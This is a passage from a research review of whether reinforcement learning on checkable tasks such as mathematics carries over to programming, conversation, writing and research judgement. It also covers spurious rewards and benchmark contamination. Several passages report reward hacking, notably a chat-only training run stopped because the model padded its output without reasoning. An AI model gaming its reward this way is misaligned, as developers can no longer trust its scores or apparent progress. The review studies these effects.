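During the longer training run, the gap between mathematics and other domains widened. After 100 steps, the model had gained 1.74 points in mathematics and lost 0.31 elsewhere, a gap of 2.06. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.72 and lost 1.47, a gap of 6.19. Nearly three quarters of the widening came from further improvement in mathematics and the rest from decline elsewhere, although Hu and colleagues read it as falling generalisability.

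Hu and colleagues also repeated the mathematics training with a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points out-of-domain, and the second gain is also statistically significant. They still count this run as evidence of weak generalisation, because the gap between the two gains is about as large as before. The gap is a reasonable measure of specialisation, but a model that improves both in and out of domain has transferred something. Most of the out-of-domain gain came from unexpected benchmarks. MedQA rose from 20.1 to 53.5 per cent and TabFact from 55.3 to 66.2, while MBPP fell from 56.1 to 39.5. Mathematics problems don't teach medicine, so the training presumably brought out medical knowledge the model already had, or got it to answer in a usable form.

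### Similar reasoning as an explanation

Hu and colleagues think that gains carry over when two domains call for similar patterns of reasoning. To test this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 benchmark questions, and GPT-4o labelled each step of the solutions as planning, setting up, executing, checking and so on. They then compared how often each kind of step occurred in each domain, using the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions:

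J(P, Q) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)

The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge-intensive tests, and 0.69 between programming and the knowledge-intensive tests. These values fit the transfer from mathematics to programming. But the divergence is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why knowledge problems helped with mathematics while mathematics problems didn't help with the knowledge-intensive tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that the looser kind of reasoning includes the stricter kind, but they didn't test this separately.

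### Six domains instead of three

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* divides reasoning more finely, into mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. Its dataset, Guru, has about 92,000 problems across these six domains. The logic problems include puzzles about who lives in which house, and the simulation problems require predicting a short program's output without running it. Programs check most answers, and a small model judges the science answers.

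To test transfer, the Guru researchers trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each on 3,000 problems from one domain, and repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-32B. Both models had only been pretrained. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved substantially even when the training problems came from another domain. Performance in logic, simulation and tables improved little without direct training, although the larger model showed modest transfer to tables.

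In mathematics and programming, training in other domains also helped much less on the harder AIME and LiveCodeBench than on easy tests such as MATH500 and HumanEval. It did almost nothing on the tests with the lowest starting scores.

Training Qwen2.5-7B on harder mathematics problems, rather than an unfiltered mix, improved its mathematics but made it worse at easy programming tasks. Its AIME score was 21.7 per cent instead of 15.8, and its HumanEval score was 73.1 instead of 82.3. On LiveCodeBench, a harder programming test, the two versions were almost level, and on one of the two table tests the version trained on harder problems was ahead by 3.5 points.

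The researchers suggest that Qwen2.5 was pretrained on so much mathematics, programming and science that almost any reinforcement learning can bring out those abilities. In their account, logic puzzles and program simulation were rarer in pretraining, so the model had to learn something new for them. This remains a hypothesis because the experiment varied the domain of the reinforcement learning but not the pretraining data. The idea doesn't appear in the abstract of the conference version. The results are also slightly biased in favour of transfer, because the researchers picked each run's checkpoint by its average score across tests from all the domains.

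A newer experiment by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, contradicts part of the pattern. They used nearly the same six domains and trained small models on 1,000 problems from one domain at a time. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, although simulation had seemed to be one of the domains that needed its own data. Training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0 points, and mathematics was among the least useful training domains for improving the others.

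Yang and colleagues also propose a way to predict transfer during training. A training step on domain A moves the parameters against the gradient g_A, the direction in which the loss on A rises fastest. If the step has size η, its effect on the loss for domain B is approximately

change in loss on B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the step on A also reduces the loss on B. Yang and colleagues chose which domain to sample next based on how similar its gradients were, on average, to those of the other domains and how much the model was currently learning from it. Across 14 benchmarks, this method scored on average 1.6 to 2.8 points higher than three other ways of mixing domains, and it did much worse without gradient similarity. The gradients evidently contain useful information about transfer, but they don't explain why tables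 should resemble simulation more than mathematics does.

Mixing the domains worked well in both six-domain experiments. The Guru mixture matched or beat training on the target domain alone for most tests, though the mixture had 18,000 problems and the single-domain sets had 3,000. At full scale, Guru-7B scored 39.4 per cent on the house puzzles, while two models that other developers had trained from the same base, mainly on mathematics, scored 1.0 and 0.6. Guru contains puzzles of exactly this type, so this is a clear case of coverage. But on FinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports, the two mathematics models scored 37.6 and 35.1 and Guru-7B scored 34.7. How close finance appears to mathematics depends on the test.

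### Why the two studies reach opposite verdicts

Hu and colleagues and Huan and colleagues disagree less on the tests they share. Both used LiveCodeBench, and mathematics training raised scores on it in both controlled experiments, by 2.8 points in the small model and by 10.9 in Qwen3-14B. Their conclusions differ on everything else, where they used different tests. Huan and colleagues did not test law or finance, and Hu and colleagues did not test planning, conversation or instruction following. The closest match is medicine, where the results are not clearly opposed. HeadQA scores rose by 2.6 points in Qwen3-14B, while in the small model PubMedQA scores rose by 2.0 and MedQA scores fell by 2.8.

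The averaging method also explains some of the difference, and this part can be calculated. With equal weights, the small model's out-of-domain loss becomes a slight gain. Hu and colleagues also calculated relative gains for the 18 released models, similar to those in Huan and colleagues' index, and the average out-of-domain change went from −3.19 points to +90.6 per cent. A few models with very low starting scores produce that figure, and the median is still slightly negative, at about −1.6 per cent. The choice of measure can't explain the Qwen3-14B result, because that model also improved in percentage points on all eight out-of-domain tests.

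The starting model is probably the most important difference, but the evidence for this is indirect. DeepSeek had already trained the small model to reason step by step, and it began with 84.2 per cent on MATH500. Further mathematics training raised its AIME 2024 score by 4.0 points. Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, gained 42.7 points on the same exam. A model that barely improves at mathematics has little improvement to carry over to other domains. A freshly pretrained model can also gain on many tests at once by learning to work through a question and finish with a clear answer, as Qwen3-14B-Base may have done on the planning test. The Llama run also supports this explanation, since that model had more room to improve in mathematics and gained in other domains too. But it also differs from the 1.5-billion-parameter model in size and family, so the comparison doesn't isolate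 the cause.

Starting with a model straight from pretraining doesn't guarantee broad transfer, either. The Guru models also started this way, but their performance on logic and simulation barely changed without training data from those domains.

Size is a weaker candidate explanation, since the released models don't show that larger ones transfer better. DeepCoder gained 4.01 points out-of-domain at 1.5 billion parameters but lost 5.68 at 14 billion, and OREAL went from a gain of 8.44 at 7 billion to almost no change at 32 billion. This doesn't show that size hurts, because the base models also differed in how well they did to begin with. All of these models are small by the standards of commercial systems.

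Researchers could separate these causes by giving a fresh and an already tuned version of one model the same mathematics training, then testing both on law, medicine, finance and the tests that Huan and colleagues used. None of these groups ran this fairly simple experiment. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues instead study transfer in a 7-billion-parameter model whose post-training contains only puzzles and no mathematics. They still describe the conditions under which reinforcement learning transfers, and the reasons it does, as "under-explored".

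## From tasks with checkable answers to open-ended ones

Nearly every test in the experiments so far, including those of law and medicine, has answers that a program can mark. Much valuable work can't be marked this way. For example, no program can confirm that a report is well argued or that a research idea deserves a year's work.

For open-ended work, developers usually rely on a reward model, and the model in training may learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses (reward hacking). *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) observes that models trained for open-ended writing without a verifier tend to produce fluent text of low quality. Developers could avoid much of this trouble if training on mathematics also improved open-ended work. This makes such transfer more important than transfer from mathematics to programming, since a program can check answers in both of those domains.

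### Separating the prompts from the reward

Mathematics training and chat training usually differ in both the questions the model practises on and how its answers earn a reward. In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, using the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each copy went through 5,000 prompts 15 times.

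The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from the web with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came either from a verifier, which checks the final answer, or from a reward model, which is not given a known answer.

Two tests measured open-ended conversation: AlpacaEval 2, with 805 instructions, and Arena-Hard, with 500 prompts. In both, another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, compared each response with one from an early version of GPT-4. The scores are win rates in per cent, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are adjusted for response length.

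| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

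Mathematics training with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, which is substantial transfer, but chat training raised it to 61.2. Keeping the mathematics prompts but changing the reward added 4.4 points, and keeping the verifier but changing the prompts added 5.2. Changing both, to web questions with a reward model, added 17.9. Yin and colleagues explain that the choice of reward matters mainly when a prompt leaves room for responses to differ beyond the final answer, and a request to calculate a probability leaves little. The design could not include verifier training on chat requests that have no known answer, because a verifier can't mark them.

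The paper doesn't report spillover ratios, but its scores are enough to calculate them. On AlpacaEval, mathematics training gained 25.6 points and chat training gained 56.9, a ratio of 0.45. On Arena-Hard the gains were 37.7 and 52.9, a ratio of 0.71. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other starting models, and the ratios for the third are much lower:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval gain, mathematics / chat | Ratio | Arena-Hard gain, mathematics / chat | Ratio |
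|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 25.6 / 56.9 | 0.45 | 37.7 / 52.9 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 21.4 / 49.4 | 0.43 | 23.4 / 39.5 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.5 / 14.3 | 0.17 | 1.2 / 19.9 | 0.06 |

The ratios also depend on how much chat training is used for the denominator. With 1,000 chat prompts instead of 5,000, the chat copy of the 4B model reached only 34.8 on AlpacaEval, and the ratio would be 0.84. Chat scores were still rising at 5,000 prompts, so a larger run would probably push the ratio below 0.45.

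An earlier experiment at Tencent found a similar gap. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen3-8B-Base only on math and science questions with known answers, and another on a mixture that included general conversation. After 450 steps, the two copies scored about the same on MATH500 (86.8 and 87.8), but the first scored 71.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 84.8 for the second.

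### The judge and the length of the answers

A language model judged these comparisons, and the chat copy had trained against a reward model that may score the same stylistic habits highly. If so, the comparisons overstate the gains from chat training, and the spillover ratio comes out too low.

Yin and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compare three of the models again. It was much harsher, scoring all three lower than the first judge had. On AlpacaEval, the mathematics copy fell to 8.9 and the chat copy to 21.9, though their order didn't change. The researchers published no score for the base model under this judge, so the ratio can only be bounded. Gemini would presumably have scored the base model lower too, between 0 and 4.3, which gives a ratio between 0.26 and 0.41. The same reasoning gives a ratio between 0.45 and 0.81 for Arena-Hard. At least on AlpacaEval, the first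 judge does not seem to have understated the spillover.

Length matters because judges often prefer longer answers. On AlpacaEval, the median response was about 440 tokens for the mathematics copy, 668 for the base model and 729 for the chat copy. The chat copy still led on the version of Arena-Hard's score that discounts length and formatting, with 77.0 against the mathematics copy's 62.8. This supports the advantage of chat training, but the base model has no such score, so the ratio can't be corrected in the same way.

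### From chat back to mathematics

Transfer from chat to mathematics was nearly complete on MATH500, where the chat copy scored 79.2 and the mathematics copy 79.8, a spillover ratio of 0.93. It was weaker on the harder AIME exams of 2024 to 2026, where the base model scored 7.7, the chat copy 11.7 and the mathematics copy 14.3, a ratio of 0.61.

Coverage explains little of this, since only 4.4 per cent of the chat prompts, or about 220, were about mathematics. It could explain more of the chat copy's gain in programming, because 24 per cent of the prompts were about technology and computing. But the mathematics copy gained just as much on HumanEval after training on almost no programming prompts.

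A model can get better at mathematics without anyone checking its answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may recognise some correct reasoning. Training probably also draws out ability the base model already had. A thousand chat prompts were enough to raise the MATH500 score to 76.4, which accounted for more than half of the eventual gain, and the base model could already solve many of the AIME problems occasionally. In single attempts, the copy trained on mathematics scored almost twice as high as the base model. With 32 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 33.3 per cent, compared with 36.7 per cent for the copy trained on chat and 38.9 per cent for the copy trained on mathematics.

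Zeng and colleagues got much worse results from chat training alone. Their model had to write out its thinking before answering. When they trained it only on general conversation, both the thinking and the answers became much longer after about 50 steps but contained no real reasoning, and they stopped the run at around 150 steps because of reward hacking. Mixing in mathematics and science prevented this. Yin and colleagues trained for only 60 steps, did not ask for separate thinking, and capped responses at 3,072 tokens, which may have kept the same failure from developing. Their result shows that a short run of chat training can improve a model's mathematics, but not that it could replace mathematics training.

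### How much depends on the starting point

Qwen3-4B-Base did badly in conversation partly because it often failed to stop. A quarter of its Arena-Hard responses hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2 per cent after mathematics training. Any training that taught the model to finish its answers would help it win some Arena-Hard comparisons.

The timing of the gains suggests that this mattered a great deal. After one pass through the mathematics prompts, MATH500 had already risen to 75.6, but AlpacaEval was 3.0, slightly below the base model's score, and HumanEval had fallen from 58.5 to 7.3. After five passes, AlpacaEval was 27.2 and HumanEval was 81.1. Yin and colleagues think that scores after the first pass mostly reflect how quickly each model learned the format of a response. During the last ten passes, the mathematics copy gained only another 2.7 points on AlpacaEval, while the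 chat copy gained 18.8. The spillover ratio for those ten passes alone is 0.14.

Format can't be the whole explanation, though. The researchers also trained a copy to imitate 5,000 example conversations, which should have taught it when to stop, but its AlpacaEval score fell to 2.6.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is different because Meta had already tuned it to follow instructions. Mathematics training with a verifier hardly improved its conversation, and the gain of 1.2 points on Arena-Hard is too small to distinguish from zero. Chat training showed that the model could still improve. Even the mathematics prompts added 9.1 points on AlpacaEval when the reward model scored the answers.

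A further experiment applied the mathematics training to a version of Qwen3-4B that had already been trained for chat. The model's AlpacaEval score dropped from 61.2 to 52.2, while its Arena-Hard score barely changed, from 79.4 to 80.2. This setup is probably closer to that of commercial developers, who already give their models chat training, so the ratios of 0.45 and 0.71 are likely too optimistic for them. However, all of this evidence comes from very small models.

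### Two guesses about the size of the spillover

Before these results appeared, Gavin Leech wrote in *AI in 2025*, his review of that year, that generalisation from tasks with a verifier to tasks without one "remains unclear even after two years of trying". In the discussion that followed, he guessed that the spillover to tasks without a verifier was under 10 per cent, where 100 per cent would mean that performance on them improved in full proportion to performance on tasks with one.

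Another measure, which a reader proposed, is how many times more samples a model needs when it trains on a different task instead of the target task. The reader guessed 3 to 10 times for closely related tasks, such as training on more olympiad problems to get better at judging which of two proofs is clearer.

The two guesses are about different quantities. Leech meant the improvement on unchecked tasks divided by the improvement on checked ones, which resembles Huan and colleagues' Transferability Index. The reader compared the amounts of training needed to produce equal results. The spillover ratio differs from both because it compares the results of equal amounts of training.

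Converting one measure into another requires knowing how performance grows with training. If gains are proportional to the number of samples, the guess that 3 to 10 times as many samples are needed gives a spillover ratio between 0.33 and 0.10. If gains grow with the square root of the number of samples, the same guess gives a ratio between 0.58 and 0.32. Where extra training has almost stopped helping, the ratio could be close to 1.

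Yin and colleagues' scores allow a rough estimate of each. Leech's quantity depends on how one compares gains in mathematics and conversation. The mathematics copy gained 8.2 points on MATH500 and 25.6 on AlpacaEval, so in points the conversation gain is over 300 per cent of the mathematics gain. As shares of the distance to a perfect score, the gains are 29 per cent in mathematics and 27 per cent in conversation, which makes the second about 93 per cent of the first. Both estimates are far above Leech's guess, but they come from the fresh Qwen model, which had a lot to gain because its starting score was low.

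Training on 5,000 mathematics prompts brought AlpacaEval to 29.9, while 1,000 chat prompts brought it to 34.8. Matching the chat score would therefore take more than five times as many mathematics prompts, which is within the range of the guess. Measured by generated answers, the multiple is more than four, because the larger run took four times as many training steps. But no fixed multiple applies at higher scores. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with a verifier on 230,000 web questions, reached only 30.3. More checkable questions of the same sort may never get a model to 61.2.

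Neither guess rests on measurements of a frontier model. Leech acknowledged that he didn't know which tasks the labs train on, and therefore which ones belong in the denominator. Another reader objected that a current Claude model can describe a paper and suggest follow-up experiments far better than a model that has only been pretrained. That is surely true, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of verifiable rewards from that of other post-training.

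The report on *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large open model, describes training with verifiers for logic, code, science and instruction following, and with a reward model for tasks without checkable answers. If the model writes well, it is hard to tell how much each kind of training contributed.

### Writing

Longer and more creative writing seems to benefit less from checkable training than ordinary conversation does. Zeng and colleagues tested the model that Huan and colleagues had trained on mathematics alone, along with others from the same base. It scored 76.9 on Arena-Hard but 1.2 on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks. General-Reasoner's 14-billion-parameter version, trained on checkable questions from many subjects, scored 76.5 and 6.3, and Alibaba's own finished model scored 86.3 and 7.2. A score of 1.2 is so low that the model may not have produced usable text at all. Even so, a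 good result in conversation doesn't guarantee one in writing.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) found a wider gap between released models. It compared several models that had learned to reason on mathematics with models trained to think before answering chat prompts. A reward model scored the second group's answers during training. The chat-trained models scored 10 to 25 points higher on average across tests of chat and creative writing, though other differences between the finished models may have contributed.

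Reasoning at length also helps writing less than it helps mathematics. *R2-Write* (2026) compared the Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that answer without thinking first. Thinking improved scores on two writing tests, but the gains were much smaller than on the math tests MATH500 and AIME. In *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026), a method for improving reasoning left creative-writing scores largely unchanged, though some skills improved slightly.

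A checkable task closer to writing might transfer better. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on a word-association game whose answers a program can check. It then tested them on stories, humour, metaphors and other creative tasks, most of which did not resemble the game. All three models improved on 8 of the 23 measures, and at least two improved on 15. If every score had moved up or down at random, the expected counts would be about 3 and 11 or 12, so the game probably helped somewhat. The training also had drawbacks. One trained model produced longer reasoning and broke a puzzle's rule against using a word in two groups 17 times, compared with 7 for its base model.

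The only evidence on frontier models comes from remarks by developers and users. In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked about GPT-5.2's writing and said the company had "screwed that up". Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) reports that users found the model's prose harder to read than that of earlier models, particularly GPT-4.5. According to Futurism's *Regression to Mean*, Altman explained that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering.

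If skill in reasoning and coding carried over to writing automatically, GPT-5.2's writing should have suffered less from OpenAI's neglect. But the comparison with GPT-4.5 doesn't settle this, because GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model and its better prose may have come from pretraining. GPT-5.2's writing might also have been even worse without the training in reasoning.

### Judgement and research taste

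Researchers use "taste" for the ability to pick a promising direction before anyone can see the outcome. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) tested ten frontier models on 300 articles from six disciplines. Without tools, Claude Fable 5 and three Qwen models scored roughly 20 to 33, the benchmark's grade E, although these models are strong at mathematics and programming. With structured tools, they scored between 47 and 52, so part of what they lacked was probably information or a procedure rather than taste. The test doesn't show how much training in checkable domains helped, because it didn't include the same models from before that training.

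Two other projects trained judgement directly. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with the research community's response to papers, and the model's judgement carried over to later papers and to fields it had not been trained on. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) extracted 502 choices from records of AI agents at work, each with a later outcome that showed which option was better. The researchers had a student model learn from a teacher that had access to which option the outcome supported. The student improved on questions from tasks it had not seen, and its advice helped agents finish more tasks.

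This is transfer from some judgements to others, and isn't evidence about whether training on mathematics improves taste. But both projects found a way to check judgements that seemed uncheckable, by waiting for the outcome or the community's response. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) does something similar for writing, by turning the assessment of quality into a game in which players vote on which of them is the odd one out, and a program checks their votes against the right answer. The trained model did better than the original at creative writing and also at mathematics. Open-ended tasks can therefore become checkable as researchers invent new checks, and a developer who finds a check for a task can train on it directly instead of relying on transfer. Leech's broader view is that much recent progress consists of bringing more tasks into training in this way.

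### A forecast from March 2025

In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning on language models "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". He allowed that feedback from AI models and longer chains of reasoning might help, but expected a fixed-size improvement from them. He also wrote that if mathematics were "solved", he could not estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might fail.

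Read strictly, the forecast doesn't fit Yin and colleagues' results for Qwen, which gained 37.7 points on Arena-Hard from training on mathematics alone. That gain is meaningful by most standards, even if the model learned partly to finish its answers. The forecast fits the results for Llama and for the chat-trained copy of Qwen much better.

The evidence for a fixed-size improvement is also mixed. Training with a verifier leveled off at 30 to 35 on AlpacaEval. But Ruthenis expected the ceiling for softer kinds of feedback, and scores from chat training with a reward model rose from 34.8 to 46.4 to 61.2 as the number of prompts increased from 1,000 to 3,000 to 5,000. These results don't rule out a ceiling beyond 5,000 prompts.

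Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), one forecaster's review, gives a rough picture of frontier models in mid-2026 by comparing predictions made in January with the situation on 13 August. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of expectations. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs or counterexamples, and several systems had perfect scores at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad. Whether Olympiad proofs count as easy to check is disputed. The forecaster still considered agents' writing poor, and expected weak reliability and judgement to prevent them from organising a wedding on their own.

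AI systems have progressed faster in mathematics than in writing and judgement, roughly as Ruthenis predicted. This is weak evidence for his explanation, because developers may have trained harder on mathematics, as Altman said of OpenAI's priorities. Strong writing from a later model wouldn't refute it if developers had trained that model on writing. His exception may already apply, depending on what counts as solving mathematics, which he didn't define.

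## Gains that come from the format, the base model or a leaked test

The small Qwen models got better at conversation after mathematics training partly because they learned to finish their answers. Scores can also rise when the training teaches nothing about the subject. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with rewards that had little or no connection to the correct answers, and one family of models still improved.

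### Rewards that ignore the correct answer

Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics during pretraining. It started at 49.4 per cent on MATH500. Shao and colleagues trained copies of it for 300 steps with GRPO and changed only the rule for giving out rewards:

| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| True | the correct final answer | 29.1 |
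| Majority | the answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong | the same, using only problems where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | any final answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues restate the gains from true and random rewards in the latest version of their paper, from February 2026. The other three figures come from the first version.

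Rewarding answers at random therefore produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct ones. Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI mostly stayed flat or got worse with random and wrong rewards. Any gains from random and wrong rewards were also smaller on newer questions. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with true rewards and 10.2 with either random or wrong ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after all these models' training cutoffs, true rewards had a clear advantage and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

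### How a coin toss can raise a score

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its MATH500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9 per cent of those answers right, and 28.0 per cent of the answers without code. (A table in the paper gives 35.0 for the second figure, but only 28.0 fits the overall score of 49.4.) The model could therefore improve a great deal just by using code more often. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to 95.6 per cent. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3 per cent of the improvement came from questions on which the model switched from plain language to code.

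Shao and colleagues also got some of this gain without training, by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2, which helps explain why the other families gained so little, since they had no useful coding habit to strengthen.

Random rewards can strengthen a habit, even though they should push a given token's probability up as often as down, since GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group. Shao and colleagues attribute the imbalance to clipping, a rule that discourages an update from changing a token's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20 per cent. Once the probability rises past the upper limit, only downward pushes work, so on average it comes back down. Below the lower limit, only upward pushes work.

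*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it can only cross the lower limit, where the pushes on balance raise its probability. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either. Random rewards therefore tend to make the model more certain of what it was already likely to write.

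When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer steadily raised accuracy and the use of code over 650 steps, though some runs still went up or down by chance. This is fairly good evidence that clipping caused the rise. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) confirms that clipping makes a model's output more predictable under random rewards, but also finds that making output more predictable doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

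The coding habit doesn't explain everything either. Shao and colleagues rewarded an answer only if it met the original condition and contained no Python. The format reward then stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward helped as much as before on MATH500. Wrong answers may be useful because many are close to the right ones, so the reasoning that led to them was mostly sound. With true rewards, the model used more code at first and then less as its plain-language reasoning improved, which suggests it was learning something beyond the habit.

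Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same researchers put irrelevant text in the prompt and raised the untrained model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as the random rewards added. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers and official and standardised results for the same models. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat showing the untrained model a few examples, which requires no training.

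### Whether Qwen had seen the test

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had memorised MATH500, so they gave models only the beginning of each question and let them continue. When given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question, which is about powers of 2, word for word and then solved it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

The table shows how often each model completed a question exactly, in per cent, after seeing its first 60 per cent:

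| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the shortened MATH500 questions, but only 2.0 per cent of those from LiveMathBench, which appeared after the model's release. It is hard to see how a model could answer half of the incomplete MATH500 questions unless they were in its training data. MinervaMath is an older benchmark but shows almost no sign of this, so age is only a rough guide to whether a test has leaked.

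This establishes that Qwen had seen much of MATH500, but not that random rewards work by bringing out memorised answers. For that, Wu and colleagues needed problems that could not have leaked. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five calculation steps, and separately on 700 with ten. Because the answers have many decimal places, an exact match would almost never occur. The reward therefore depended on how close the model's answer a was to the true answer b:

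reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero.) With this reward, performance on 300 held-back expressions improved steadily. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced at most small gains, which faded between the fifth and tenth steps. When Wu and colleagues reversed the reward, performance collapsed.

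Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains the gains from random rewards. Their experiment doesn't quite separate the two explanations, because the generated problems are not only new but also different in kind from those in MATH500: they all need the same long calculation. If random rewards work by making a model choose its best strategy more often, as Shao and colleagues think, they should also do little on problems that allow hardly any choice of strategy. Fresh competition problems are a closer match to MATH500. Random rewards change scores on AIME 2025 only slightly, which supports Wu and colleagues, although that exam has only 30 questions. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* offers a model of how random rewards can help even without contamination. Memory probably accounts for much of the gain on MATH500, and the coding habit and the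 format of the answers for some of the rest.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tries to locate the memorised answers in particular layers of the network. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That rule would also count any question the model had learned to solve without memorising the answer, so the method assumes part of its conclusion.

Contamination may also affect the transfer experiments. Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3, and Huan and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both trained Qwen3 models and used MATH500. If recalled answers inflated the gains in mathematics, the Transferability Index, which divides by those gains, would understate transfer. It would overstate transfer if a test outside mathematics had leaked.

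### Answers that a program can read

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, partly controlled for answers that the marking program can't read. They took theorems from undergraduate mathematics, removed one condition from each to make a false statement, and trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples that a program could check. They first trained the model to imitate 1,000 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on about 3,500 further statements. None of the training problems came from the general mathematics tests used afterwards.

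The model scored 13 per cent on MATH500 before its training on counterexamples, 55 per cent after imitation and 65 per cent after reinforcement learning. Zouak and colleagues report that the first score was so low largely because the model didn't put its answers in the format the marking program required, which imitation fixed. Yin and colleagues measured 71.6 per cent on the same test for Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model of the same size and family. The test settings differ, so the comparison is loose, but it indicates that a model like this can reach 65 per cent without any counterexample training.

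GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, is a better measure of how much skill transferred. The original model already scored 83 per cent there, so the scoring program must have been able to read most of its answers. Imitation left the score at 82, and reinforcement learning raised it to 88. With 1,319 questions, a gain of 5 points is unlikely to be chance. It is probably real transfer from finding counterexamples to ordinary problems, about a tenth the size of the 52-point rise on MATH500. Some of the gain could still be format learning, because some of the 17 per cent originally marked wrong could have been correct answers the program couldn't read.

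The same imitation training that added 42 points on MATH500 made the model much worse at a related task. Zouak and colleagues gave the model 347 true theorems, using the prompt from training, and counted how often it recognised that no counterexample exists. The original model did so for 27 per cent of them. After imitation training it did so for none, because it had seen only false statements and had learned to produce something that looked like a counterexample every time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete success raised the figure to 65 per cent. Here too the starting figure is unreliable. When asked more plainly whether each theorem was true, the original model gave no verdict on 62 per cent of them because it reached its length limit while still reasoning.

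### What repeated attempts reveal

Researchers who test for elicitation with many attempts usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

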